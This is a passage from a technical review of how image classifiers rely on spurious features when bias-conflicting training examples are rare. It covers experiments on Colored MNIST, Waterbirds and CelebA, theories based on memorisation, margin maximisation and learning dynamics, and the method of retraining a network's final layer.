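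Networks can easily detect this feature. Compton and colleagues trained one to tell two of the collections from the other two using only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image, and it was right 99.6% of the time. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data did harm, accuracy rose on the bias-aligned patients and fell on the bias-conflicting ones. Reliance on the hospital would produce this pattern, whereas we would not expect better use of the signs of disease to lower accuracy on either group.

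Compton and colleagues removed the correlation between hospital and disease by discarding images, mostly of patients without the disease, until the disease was equally common in both hospitals. This usually helped, and it improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where the second hospital's data had been harmful. But it reduced accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where that data had been useful. Discarding images raised the share of bias-conflicting examples but left fewer images to learn from, which probably explains the reductions.

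A group can also be rare in the training set, or missing from it, with little loss of accuracy. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the size of the training set constant and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. One of their networks had to tell even digits from odd ones in images coloured red or green. Colour was unrelated to the label, and accuracy on each colour hardly depended on how many training images had that colour. But accuracy on high or low digits fell sharply as those digits became rarer.

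The effect of leaving a group out of training also varied in their medical data. Accuracy on chest X-rays of older patients was the same with or without such patients in the training set, while accuracy on skin images from one source fell by almost 10% without images from that source. The best predictor of the effect was how differently the network already represented the two groups. How rare the group had been, how accurate the network had been on it and how balanced its classes were did not predict the effect reliably. Most of these networks had first trained on a random sample containing every group, so they had already seen the group even when its later share was 0%. But the relationship between representation and the effect also held for networks trained from scratch.

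So the steep fall in accuracy on Colored MNIST comes from rarity combined with a colour that predicts the digit, not from rarity alone.

### Chance correlations in small samples

When a class has few examples, an irrelevant feature can predict it by pure chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a small class of n examples, the positives, and a larger class of negatives. Take an irrelevant feature that half of all images have, such as a bird facing left. The probability that all n positives have it is (1/2)ⁿ, and the probability that none of them has it is the same. Therefore:

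P(feature is the same in all n positives) = 2 · (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n)

With three positives the probability is 1/4. With ten it is 1/512, or about 0.2%, and each further positive halves it again.

A few images can share many features by chance. Among 1,000 independent features that each appear in half of all images, about 250 would be the same in all of three positive examples, and about two would be the same in all of ten. With 20 positive examples, the chance that even one feature is the same in all of them falls to about 0.2%. Features of real images are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they help to explain why a handful of bias-conflicting images is so little use. Colored MNIST at a 0.5% share has about three images of each digit in each unusual colour, and three images of a green 7 will have many things in common besides being sevens.

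Negatives can correct some of these accidental correlations. Suppose there are three positives, all facing left, and 300 negatives. About half of the negatives will face left, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The rule "left-facing means positive" therefore fails on about 150 training images, so training is likely to steer the network away from it.

But negative examples help little if few of them have the feature. In Hackstein and Bender's example, a copyright tag appears on all three positive images and on 1% of the 300 negatives, so a rule based on the tag makes only three errors in 303 images.

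Negatives also can't rule out a combination of features. The rule "positive if the image has the core feature and faces left" is correct for all three positives, and for every negative too, because no negative has the core feature. Adding more negatives would therefore not show that the rule is wrong, but one right-facing positive would.

Hackstein and Bender found that accuracy can change even when the bias-conflicting share stays fixed. They used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and linked the hospital to the label so that 90% of positives and 10% of negatives had the hospital cue. They kept the number of positives at 100 and varied the number of negatives, which left the bias-conflicting share at 10%. Unbiased accuracy was lowest with 100 negatives, rose as they added more, and fell again at 3,000. By then the number of bias-conflicting images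 had grown from 20 to 310, but only ten of them were positives. Severe class imbalance also makes training harder, so the scarcity of bias-conflicting positives does not explain the whole drop.

A similar pattern appeared without a deliberate hospital cue, in two tasks with faces and one with tissue. Doubling the data from 100 positives and 1,000 negatives to 200 and 2,000 raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 4 to 7 points under standard training. Tripling the negatives from 1,000 to 3,000 while keeping the same 100 positives lowered it by 2 to 4 points. The class of the added examples can matter more than their number.

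### Does the curve hold for newer networks?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, accuracy also mostly falls as bias-conflicting examples become rarer, but its level varies widely between experiments. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) includes standard training on BiasedMNIST, another dataset of digits with colour as the spurious feature, using a network that does far more computation per image than Nam and colleagues' network. Mertia and colleagues trained only a linear classifier, with weights that balance the classes, on fixed features from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text from the internet. They tested it on BFFHQ and on BAR, a set of photographs of six actions, usually in their typical settings.

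| Experiment | Measure | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues | unbiased | – | 35.3% | 50.3% | 62.3% | 77.6% |
| BiasedMNIST, *Bias In, Bias Out?* | overall | 66.1% | 75.1% | 88.9% | – | – |
| BFFHQ with CLIP, Mertia and colleagues | worst-group | – | 78.0% | 82.8% | 87.6% | 92.0% |
| BAR with CLIP, Mertia and colleagues | worst-group | – | – | 70.4% | – | 78.9% |

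At the same share of bias-conflicting examples, the BiasedMNIST network scores almost 40 points higher than the Colored MNIST network. Halving the share still lowers its accuracy by 12 to 14 points, about as much as for the Colored MNIST network, but the steep decline occurs at lower shares. Both the images and the network differ, so it is unclear which is responsible.

The curve for CLIP looks much flatter. On BFFHQ, raising the share from 0.5% to 5% adds 14 points of worst-group accuracy, compared with 47 points of bias-conflicting accuracy on Colored MNIST. But the relative drop in error is similar. The tenfold increase divides the worst-group error by 2.8 on BFFHQ (from 22% to 8%) and the bias-conflicting error by 2.9 on Colored MNIST (from 72% to 25%). This agreement could be a coincidence, since the measures and tasks differ, but it shows that a small gain in accuracy can be a large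 relative reduction in error. CLIP starts with useful features from its pretraining, which are discussed in a later section.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports severe failures. Networks without any correction often classified every minority training image correctly, but in several cases their worst-group accuracy on new images was below 10%. The effect was particularly strong in the dataset versions with a stronger correlation and two minority groups instead of one.

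*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two large models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures of ordinary questions and questions affected by spurious correlations. As the proportion of affected questions rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, accuracy on affected questions improved and accuracy on ordinary ones declined. The test questions involved types of spurious correlation absent from the fine-tuning data, so the models did not improve just by learning particular exceptions. But the lowest proportion above zero was 20%, well above the range in which the smaller image classifiers lost most of their accuracy.

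## Why do networks use the spurious feature when counterexamples are present?

Networks often learn the spurious feature before the core feature, and they can then fit the few bias-conflicting examples by memorising them. Experiments support both parts of this explanation, but neither part applies to every case. In some theoretical settings, networks use the spurious feature without memorising anything, and in others they use it even though the core feature is simple and always correct.

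### Ease of learning

When Nam and colleagues swapped the core and spurious features in Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, the bias did almost no harm. The table compares the two arrangements when 1% of training examples are bias-conflicting. The drop is how far unbiased accuracy falls below that of the same network trained on unbiased data.

| Dataset | Network must identify | Spurious feature | Relative drop in accuracy |
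|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 47.8% |
| | colour | digit | 0.03% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | object | distortion | 71.6% |
| | distortion | object | 1.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | object | distortion | 73.6% |
| | distortion | object | 1.2% |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength cannot explain the difference. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers unbiased accuracy and benign if it does not. They conclude that a bias is malignant only when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature.

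They also tracked the training loss separately for the two kinds of example. With a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly falls to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples first rises, and starts to fall only when the aligned loss is near zero. With a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable.

We would expect this initial rise from a network that is learning the colour. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, which is a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. As the network learns that most green digits are, say, fours, the probability it gives to "seven" for a green 7 falls. If it falls to 1%, the loss on that image doubles to 4.6. Training on the green 7 itself raises that probability, but at this stage every image has about the same influence on training, and there are 99 bias-aligned images for each bias-conflicting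 one.

Nam and colleagues use their results to infer which feature is easier to learn, so a developer can't use their rule to predict which biases will be harmful. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, set the difficulty of each feature themselves. Their inputs are strings of bits, each +1 or −1, and in their simplest tasks each feature is a parity, the product of a chosen set of bits. The more bits a parity involves, the harder it is to learn.

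Suppose that the input has n bits, the spurious feature is a parity of s bits, the core feature is a parity of k bits, and the bias-conflicting share is c. Leaving out constants, their formulas for the gradients at the start of training give

spurious signal / core signal ≈ (1 − 2c) · n^((k − s)/2)

With 100 input bits and 5% bias-conflicting examples, a spurious feature that is two bits simpler than the core feature starts with a signal about 90 times as strong as the core feature's. If the spurious feature is instead two bits more complex, the ratio falls to 0.009. This reproduces the asymmetry between colour and digit. The formula also implies that almost any correlation gives a much simpler spurious feature the stronger initial signal.

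Images have no such bit count. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) count a feature as simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, a measure that also works for images. They tested it on photographs of boats and trucks, with the background as the spurious feature. When they spread the background's variation more evenly over all directions, a linear model relied on the background less.

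### The memorisation argument

Learning the spurious feature first does lasting harm mainly when the network doesn't later replace it with the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues, in their study of overparameterised models, argue that a network may keep the spurious feature because memorising the bias-conflicting examples can be an easier way to fit them.

After finding that large image classifiers did badly on rare groups, they reproduced the pattern with synthetic data. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1, and a is equal to y except in the bias-conflicting examples. The model does not receive y or a directly. It receives 100 core numbers, each equal to y plus random noise, and 100 spurious numbers, each equal to a plus random noise. Two properties of the data can vary:

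- The majority fraction is the fraction of examples that are bias-aligned, or one minus the bias-conflicting share.
- The spurious-core information ratio is the variance of the core noise divided by the variance of the spurious noise. The higher it is, the more clearly the spurious numbers reveal a, compared with how clearly the core numbers reveal y.

The standard version has 3,000 training examples, a bias-conflicting share of 10%, and noise variances of 100 and 1, a ratio of 100. Sagawa and colleagues trained logistic regression on random combinations of the inputs, reweighted the groups to count equally, and varied the model's size through the number of combinations. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%. Very large models fitted every training example but had a worst-group error of about 55%, and their errors were concentrated in the bias-conflicting groups. When the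 researchers replaced the spurious numbers with pure noise, large models no longer did worse than small ones.

Large models had a higher worst-group error than small ones only when both the information ratio and the share of aligned examples were high. When the information ratio was low, or when there were equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples, large models had a lower worst-group error.

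To explain this, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a simpler linear model whose inputs are one core number, one spurious number and N numbers of pure noise. If N is large enough, many different sets of weights classify every training example correctly. Gradient descent then approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The margin is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the model is right. Reweighting the groups does not change this solution.

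The noise numbers make memorisation possible. When N is large, the noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other, so the model can use it to correct that example and leave its other predictions unchanged. If σ² is the squared length of a typical noise vector, raising one example's margin by m adds about m²/σ² to the squared size of the weights. Memorising twice as many examples therefore adds about twice as much.

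Propositions 1 and 2 compare what two strategies require. Here n is the number of training examples, n_min is the number of bias-conflicting ones, and the γs are positive constants.

- Spurious feature plus memorisation: squared weight size ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min/σ²
- Core feature plus memorisation: squared weight size ≥ γ₃ · n/σ²

A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the bias-conflicting examples, while one that uses the noisy core feature has to memorise a constant fraction of all the examples. If the bias-conflicting examples are rare enough, using the spurious feature needs smaller weights, so the max-margin classifier will be closer to that strategy.

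Theorem 1 extends the comparison to models that use both features. It applies under these conditions:

- At most one training example in 2,001 (0.05%) is bias-conflicting, and there are at least 100 such examples.
- The variance of the core noise is at least 1.
- The variance of the spurious noise is at most 1/(16 log(100 · n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of bias-aligned examples.
- σ² is at most n_maj/600².
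- N is sufficiently large.

With high probability, the model then misclassifies at least two-thirds of new examples from its worst group. A reweighted model without any noise numbers misclassifies less than a quarter of such examples if one training example in 2,001 is bias-conflicting, the core noise has a variance of 1, the spurious feature is noiseless and the dataset is very large.

The first two numerical conditions together require at least 200,100 training examples. The failure occurred in simulations with only 3,000 examples and a 10% share, so the theorem shows that memorisation can cause the failure but not at what share it starts.

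### A worked example

A simplified version of the argument counts the examples each strategy has to memorise, ignoring margins and constants. Suppose there are 3,000 training examples, the spurious feature is noiseless, and the core feature has a signal of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. This is close to the synthetic data above, because averaging the 100 core numbers reduces their noise variance from 100 to 1.

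When 10% of the training examples are bias-conflicting, a rule based on the spurious feature leaves 300 examples to memorise. A rule based on the core feature leaves about 476, because noise outweighs the signal in 15.9% of examples. The network therefore has less to memorise if it uses the spurious feature. At a 20% share, it has less to memorise if it uses the core feature, which still leaves about 476 examples, while the spurious feature leaves 600.

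A model can also use both features. The rule that makes the fewest errors predicts the sign of

x_core + ½ · ln((1 − c)/c) · a

where x_core is the core reading and c is the bias-conflicting share. The last two columns of the table describe this mixed rule.

| Share | To memorise: spurious only | To memorise: core only | To memorise: mixed rule | Mixed rule's error on new bias-conflicting examples |
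|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 476 | 121 | 68% |
| 10% | 300 | 476 | 210 | 54% |
| 20% | 600 | 476 | 336 | 38% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 476 | 476 | 16% |

The mixed rule never leaves more examples to memorise than the other rules do. It still uses the spurious feature when 20% of training examples are bias-conflicting, even though the core feature alone then works better than the spurious feature alone. Reliance on the spurious feature therefore fades gradually as this share rises, which fits the smooth accuracy curves of real networks better than a sudden switch at 15.9% would.

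The noise in the core feature determines how many bias-conflicting examples are enough to favour the core rule. If its standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the core rule would leave only 68 examples to memorise, and the spurious rule would leave the same number if 2.3% of the training examples were bias-conflicting.

Doubling the dataset while keeping the share of bias-conflicting examples constant doubles every count in the table and changes none of the comparisons. The result in this example therefore depends on the share of these examples, not their number. The opposite was true in the compression model because its core rule made no errors, so only the spurious rule required a longer description as the dataset grew.

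### Does a larger model rely more on the spurious feature?

Sagawa and colleagues also varied model size on real images. For CelebA, they increased the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network. In this table of worst-group errors, "large" means that the model fits every training example.

| Training | Dataset | Best small model | Large models |
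|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reweighted | CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| | Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| | Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |
| Standard | CelebA | over 50% | over 50% |
| | Waterbirds | about 44% | about 44% |
| | Synthetic | over 48% | over 48% |

Model size made a difference only with reweighting. Reweighting makes the rare groups count as much as the common ones, so a small model that relies on the spurious feature has a high training loss, because it can't memorise the exceptions. It has to use the core feature instead. A large model can memorise the exceptions and keep using the spurious feature.

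Small models also fail under standard training, and memorisation can't be the reason. The worked example suggests a simpler reason, which is that the spurious feature helps any model that minimises the average loss on such data, whatever its size. When 10% of the examples are bias-conflicting, the mixed rule misclassifies more than half of those but only 7% of all examples from the training distribution, compared with 16% for the core feature alone.

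Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested standard training more widely. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network and of the language model BERT, and trained each model until it fitted almost all the training data. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Among pretrained models, the larger ones did consistently better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. For networks trained from scratch, size made little difference.

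Other results are mixed. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024) reports that smaller versions of BERT generally had lower worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and a dataset of US Supreme Court cases, but most compressed models did better than the original on other data. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) finds that, in a regression setting, overparameterisation generally improves minority-group performance or leaves it stable.

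Bombari and Mondelli offer a reason why large models might use a spurious feature but not get worse as they grow further. They measure reliance by combining the spurious part of one example with the core part of another and checking whether the model's output correlates with the first example's label. In ordinary linear regression with more examples than parameters, this correlation is zero on average without a penalty on large weights and usually positive with one.

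Suppose that a core feature and a spurious feature always agree. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives the same predictions as a weight of ½ on each, but the sum of the squared weights is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A penalty on large weights therefore favours splitting the weight between them. When the features agree only most of the time, splitting the weight causes some errors, and training has to balance these errors against the smaller penalty.

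Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very large model with fixed random features behaves like linear regression with such a penalty, even if the researcher applies none. In that case, the strength of the implicit penalty depends on the type of network and the amount of data, but not on how much larger the model becomes. This is consistent with the flat results under standard training, though a model with fixed random features is much simpler than a ResNet.

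They also prove that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty for average performance will therefore choose a model that relies on the spurious feature.

### When the core feature is always correct

The memorisation argument depends on the core feature being noisy. In Waterbirds, however, the bird determines the label, so a model that recognised the bird perfectly would have nothing to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold in general, and suggest that an accurate rule based on the core feature might instead require large weights.

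Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study tasks in which a linear rule based on the core feature is always right. In the simplest task, the core feature and the spurious feature are single numbers, each either +1 or −1. The max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight as long as some training examples are bias-conflicting. The correlation alone therefore doesn't explain why this classifier fails on more realistic data.

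"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" identifies two further causes. The first is geometric skew. In image data, a classifier needs larger weights to separate more images with the same margin, probably because a larger sample contains more difficult ones. Using the core feature for the whole dataset therefore requires large weights. Smaller weights are enough if the classifier uses the spurious feature for most of the bias-aligned images and relies on the core feature only as much as the few bias-conflicting images require.

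Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the bias-conflicting examples alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious feature is always +1 or −1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When bias-conflicting examples are very rare, r is close to 0 and w must be at least close to 1. When they are as hard to separate as the whole dataset, r is 1 and w can't be positive. Reversing the spurious feature reduces an example's margin by 2w, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified once w exceeds 1/2. The lower bound guarantees that w is this large only if r is below 1/16. If r is above 1/4, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that w is positive.

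The second cause, statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At the start, the average update increases the weight on the spurious feature in proportion to 1 − 2c, where c is the share of bias-conflicting examples. This is 0.9 at a 5% share and zero at 50%. Later updates reverse the increase, but they become smaller as the loss falls. The influence of the spurious feature relative to the core feature shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

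Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect of statistical skew on neural networks by changing the share of bias-conflicting examples without adding or removing any distinct image. They made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed. They then repeated the bias-aligned copies until these outnumbered the bias-conflicting ones by ten to one, which lowered the bias-conflicting share from 50% to 9%. Repetition can't change which classifier has the largest margin, yet networks trained on the skewed version relied more on the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The share therefore affects reliance on the spurious feature even when the number of distinct bias-conflicting images stays the same.

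Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute the use of the spurious feature more to maximising the margin. Their linear task has a core feature that always equals the label, a spurious feature that agrees with it 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and 298 noise features. They trained a model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified every training example correctly but had a test accuracy below 40%. The training loss was by then about one billionth, so training had not stalled.

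The spurious feature is ten times as large as the core feature, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the output. The model can use this small weight to classify the bias-aligned examples and use the noise features to fit the bias-conflicting ones. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature if the spurious feature is large enough, fewer than 10% of the training examples are bias-conflicting, and there are enough input features for each bias-conflicting example. Under these conditions, the classifier does no better than guessing on new bias-conflicting examples.

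They present this as a failure without overparameterisation, since the model has 300 parameters and 1,000 training examples. But the model only has to memorise the bias-conflicting examples, and there are only about 100 of them. The result therefore extends the memorisation argument more than it contradicts it, because what matters is whether the model can memorise the exceptions, not whether it has more parameters than examples. The number of bias-conflicting examples also matters here, which it did not in the worked example. If the number of input features stays fixed while the dataset grows, the exceptions eventually become too numerous for the theorem to apply.

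If maximising the margin is the problem, a different training objective should help. Puli and colleagues prove that in their task, with fewer features than examples, a model that gives every training example the same margin uses only the core feature, because relying on the spurious feature would give bias-aligned examples larger margins than the others. They therefore tested loss functions that increase again when a margin becomes too large. These reduced reliance on spurious features in several image and language tasks, without labels for the spurious feature in the training data.

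### Failure without memorisation

A network that receives new examples at every step gains nothing from memorising old ones. Qiu and colleagues trained small networks this way and found that a simpler spurious feature or a lower bias-conflicting share still delayed learning of the core feature. The delay was small until the correlation passed a threshold, then increased sharply.

Part of the delay follows from the size of the gradient. Suppose that there are two classes and the bias-conflicting share is 5%. A network that has learned only the spurious feature will, at best, give its prediction a probability of 95%. The remaining error is then 0.05 on bias-aligned examples and 0.95 on bias-conflicting ones. Weighting these by how common the examples are gives

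0.95 · 0.05 + 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.095

An untrained network has an error of 0.5 on every example. When 5% of the examples are bias-conflicting, the signal for learning the core feature is therefore only 19% as strong as it would be without the spurious correlation. For a share c of bias-conflicting examples, this ratio is 4c(1 − c).

Networks trained on unlimited new data eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when only 1% of the examples were bias-conflicting, although such a low share delayed learning. When data was limited, Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

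*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a more severe result for a small network that also receives new data at every step. The input is a string of d bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ, the third bit is the spurious feature, and the rest are noise.

At first, the weights on both features grow exponentially, but the spurious feature has a large head start because it depends on a single bit. Its weight soon becomes large enough to give the bias-aligned examples high margins. Their gradients then shrink, and the weight on the core feature almost stops growing. If the bias-conflicting share is far below 1/log d, then after about the time the network would normally need to learn the core feature, it has nearly perfect accuracy on bias-aligned examples and almost zero on bias-conflicting ones.

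The theorem is consistent with the eventual success at a 1% share, because it covers only a limited training time and a share that approaches zero as inputs get longer. If the share stays constant, the spurious feature stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches how often that feature predicts the label correctly, which is 95% of the time at a 5% share. The core feature can then catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar observed this in simulations and derived the catch-up time for an idealised single neuron, but they have not proved it for a whole network.

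The table shows what the two analyses imply. The catch-up times assume that the core weight starts at 0.01 and are scaled so that the time for a 5% share is 1.

| Bias-conflicting share | Core signal compared with no correlation | Relative time until the core feature catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 19% | 1 |
| 1% | 4% | 3.2 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 5.6 |

When the share of bias-conflicting examples drops from 5% to 0.5%, the core signal falls almost tenfold, while the catch-up time rises less than sixfold. These changes are not directly comparable, because a stronger spurious feature also makes the core feature grow faster in the idealised neuron.

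### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations predict different results if the core feature is always correct, if a researcher repeats the bias-aligned examples, or if training runs much longer.

| Explanation | Can the network fail if the core feature is always correct? | Repeating bias-aligned examples | Much longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation (Sagawa and colleagues) | not in their linear model | no effect in the long run | no help |
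| Geometric skew (Nagarajan and colleagues) | yes | no effect | no help |
| Statistical skew (Nagarajan and colleagues) | yes | more reliance | helps very slowly |
| Margin maximisation (Puli and colleagues) | yes | no effect in the long run | no help |
| Learning dynamics (Qiu and colleagues, LaBonte and Muthukumar) | yes | slower core learning | helps if the data is new and the share is not too low |

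More than one cause can operate in the same network. The experiment with repeated images supports the explanations based on statistical skew and learning dynamics, since repetition increased reliance on the spurious feature. But Puli and colleagues' model still failed after 50,000 passes, so slow learning can't be the whole explanation either.

Longer training seems to help only if the network cannot memorise the bias-conflicting examples. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares a simple task with and without noise specific to each example. Without the noise, the model first learns the spurious feature, then shifts to the core feature to fit the bias-conflicting examples, and ends up classifying new ones perfectly. With the noise, the model uses it to memorise the bias-conflicting examples, so its training loss reaches zero without it having to shift to the core feature.

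*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls this "spurious memorization" in neural networks, and describes the network as storing the minority examples in certain parts of the model. Photographs contain many details that could serve the same purpose as the noise, such as the position of a branch or the shape of a cloud. A large network that has already fitted all its training images is therefore likely to gain less from more passes through them than from new bias-conflicting images, whose details it has not yet memorised.

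## Do networks still learn the core feature?

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may still have learned what a waterbird looks like. An image classifier has two parts. All the layers except the last turn the image into a list of numbers, its internal features, and the final layer adds these up with a weight for each. If z is the list of features, the score for class y is

score(y) = w_y · z + b_y

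The network represents the bird if z contains enough information to identify it, and uses the bird if the weights w let that information determine the answer. In most experiments, networks trained on biased data represent the core feature much better than they use it.

### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of bias-conflicting examples. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. They also trained one network only on the images with grey backgrounds.

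| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% bias-conflicting | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 5% bias-conflicting | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 0% bias-conflicting | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Lowering the share of bias-conflicting examples from 50% to zero reduces performance by 53.5 points on ordinary images and by less than one point on grey ones. Such drops don't necessarily show that a network relies on backgrounds. The network in the last row was never trained on a background it could rely on, yet it loses 20 points when backgrounds appear, presumably because they are unfamiliar. The fair comparison for the biased networks is therefore with the balanced network.

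Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose that a gull adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the bird as a landbird. On a grey background, the gull's 2 points are enough for a correct classification, but 0.1 points would be too. High accuracy on grey images therefore shows that the bird moves the score in the right direction, but not by how much.

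The pattern was almost the same when the task was to identify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.2% to 77.4% and then 36.1%, but accuracy on backgrounds without birds stayed above 92%. Unlike in Colored MNIST, the bias lowers worst-group accuracy whichever of the two features is spurious, presumably because neither is much easier to learn than the other.

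All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs, including many of birds. They may therefore have been able to recognise birds before training on Waterbirds.

### Reading a feature out of a network

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on datasets called Dominoes. The upper half of each image shows the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The lower half shows the core feature, which is a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. Bias-conflicting examples made up 5%, 1% or 0% of the training examples.

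At a share of 0%, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. Blacking out the upper half does not cleanly test what these networks learned, because an empty half looks more like a 1 than a 0. The researchers therefore decoded the core feature from the frozen network. They recorded the network's features for new images in which all four groups were equally common, then trained a linear classifier to identify what the lower half showed from those features. If this classifier succeeds on further images, the features contain information about the lower half in a form that a final layer could use.

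With 5% or 1% bias-conflicting images, decoding was almost as accurate as a network trained on the lower halves alone. It still worked for digits and clothes, but not for vehicles, when there were no bias-conflicting images.

Decoding the core feature successfully does not prove that the network learned it, because the linear classifier also learns from the balanced images and may be using features that developed for another purpose. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on the upper digits and then decoded the lower halves from them.

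| Lower half | Decoding from a network trained only on upper digits | Decoding at a 0% share | Decoding at 1% and 5% shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | higher (99%) | higher |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | about the same | higher |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | about the same | higher |

When no training images were bias-conflicting, there is evidence that the network learned the core feature only for the digit version. For the clothes version, the core feature could be decoded just as well from features learned for telling 0 from 1. When one training image in a hundred was bias-conflicting, decoding did better than this baseline on all three datasets.

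Even random weights preserve a lot of information about the input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, decoded an object's colour perfectly from an upper layer of an untrained network. They also identified the letter in an image, out of 23 possible letters, with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Decoding can therefore overstate what a network has learned, but it can also understate it, since a linear classifier may miss information that only a more complex one could extract.

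### Retraining the final layer

If a network's features are good and only its final weights are bad, replacing those weights should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method for this deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data with standard training.
2. Take held-out images with group labels. Keep all the images in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
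3. Run these images through the network and record the inputs to its final layer, which are 2,048 numbers per image in a ResNet-50. Rescale each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Discard the old final layer and fit a new one by logistic regression.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the weights.

With two classes, written as y = +1 and y = −1, the new layer minimises

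Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The second term penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. The researchers choose its strength λ by fitting the layer on half of the held-out data and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit the layer on all the held-out data.

On Waterbirds, the balanced set contains only about 500 images, a quarter of the number of features, so a linear model can memorise them, much as a large network memorises bias-conflicting examples. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy drops from 92.9% to 87.7%. The balanced set is also too small to train a whole network. Retraining every layer from scratch on it gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%.

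The table shows worst-group accuracies on the four standard benchmarks. The CivilComments scores use 16 overlapping groups, so they are not comparable with results for the version that merges all identities.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Final layer retrained on reused training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
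| Final layer retrained on held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Retraining on held-out data roughly matches group DRO, except on MultiNLI, and needs group labels only for the held-out data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it gains 18 to 41 points over standard training, but only 7 to 9 over the standard training that Idrissi and colleagues tuned with validation group labels. The larger gain is therefore partly due to a weak baseline, though retraining on the labeled data still helps more than using the same labels for tuning.

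The new layer also lowers average accuracy on data with the training mix of groups, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. The spurious feature is a useful cue in such data, and the new layer no longer uses it.

### Why held-out data work better

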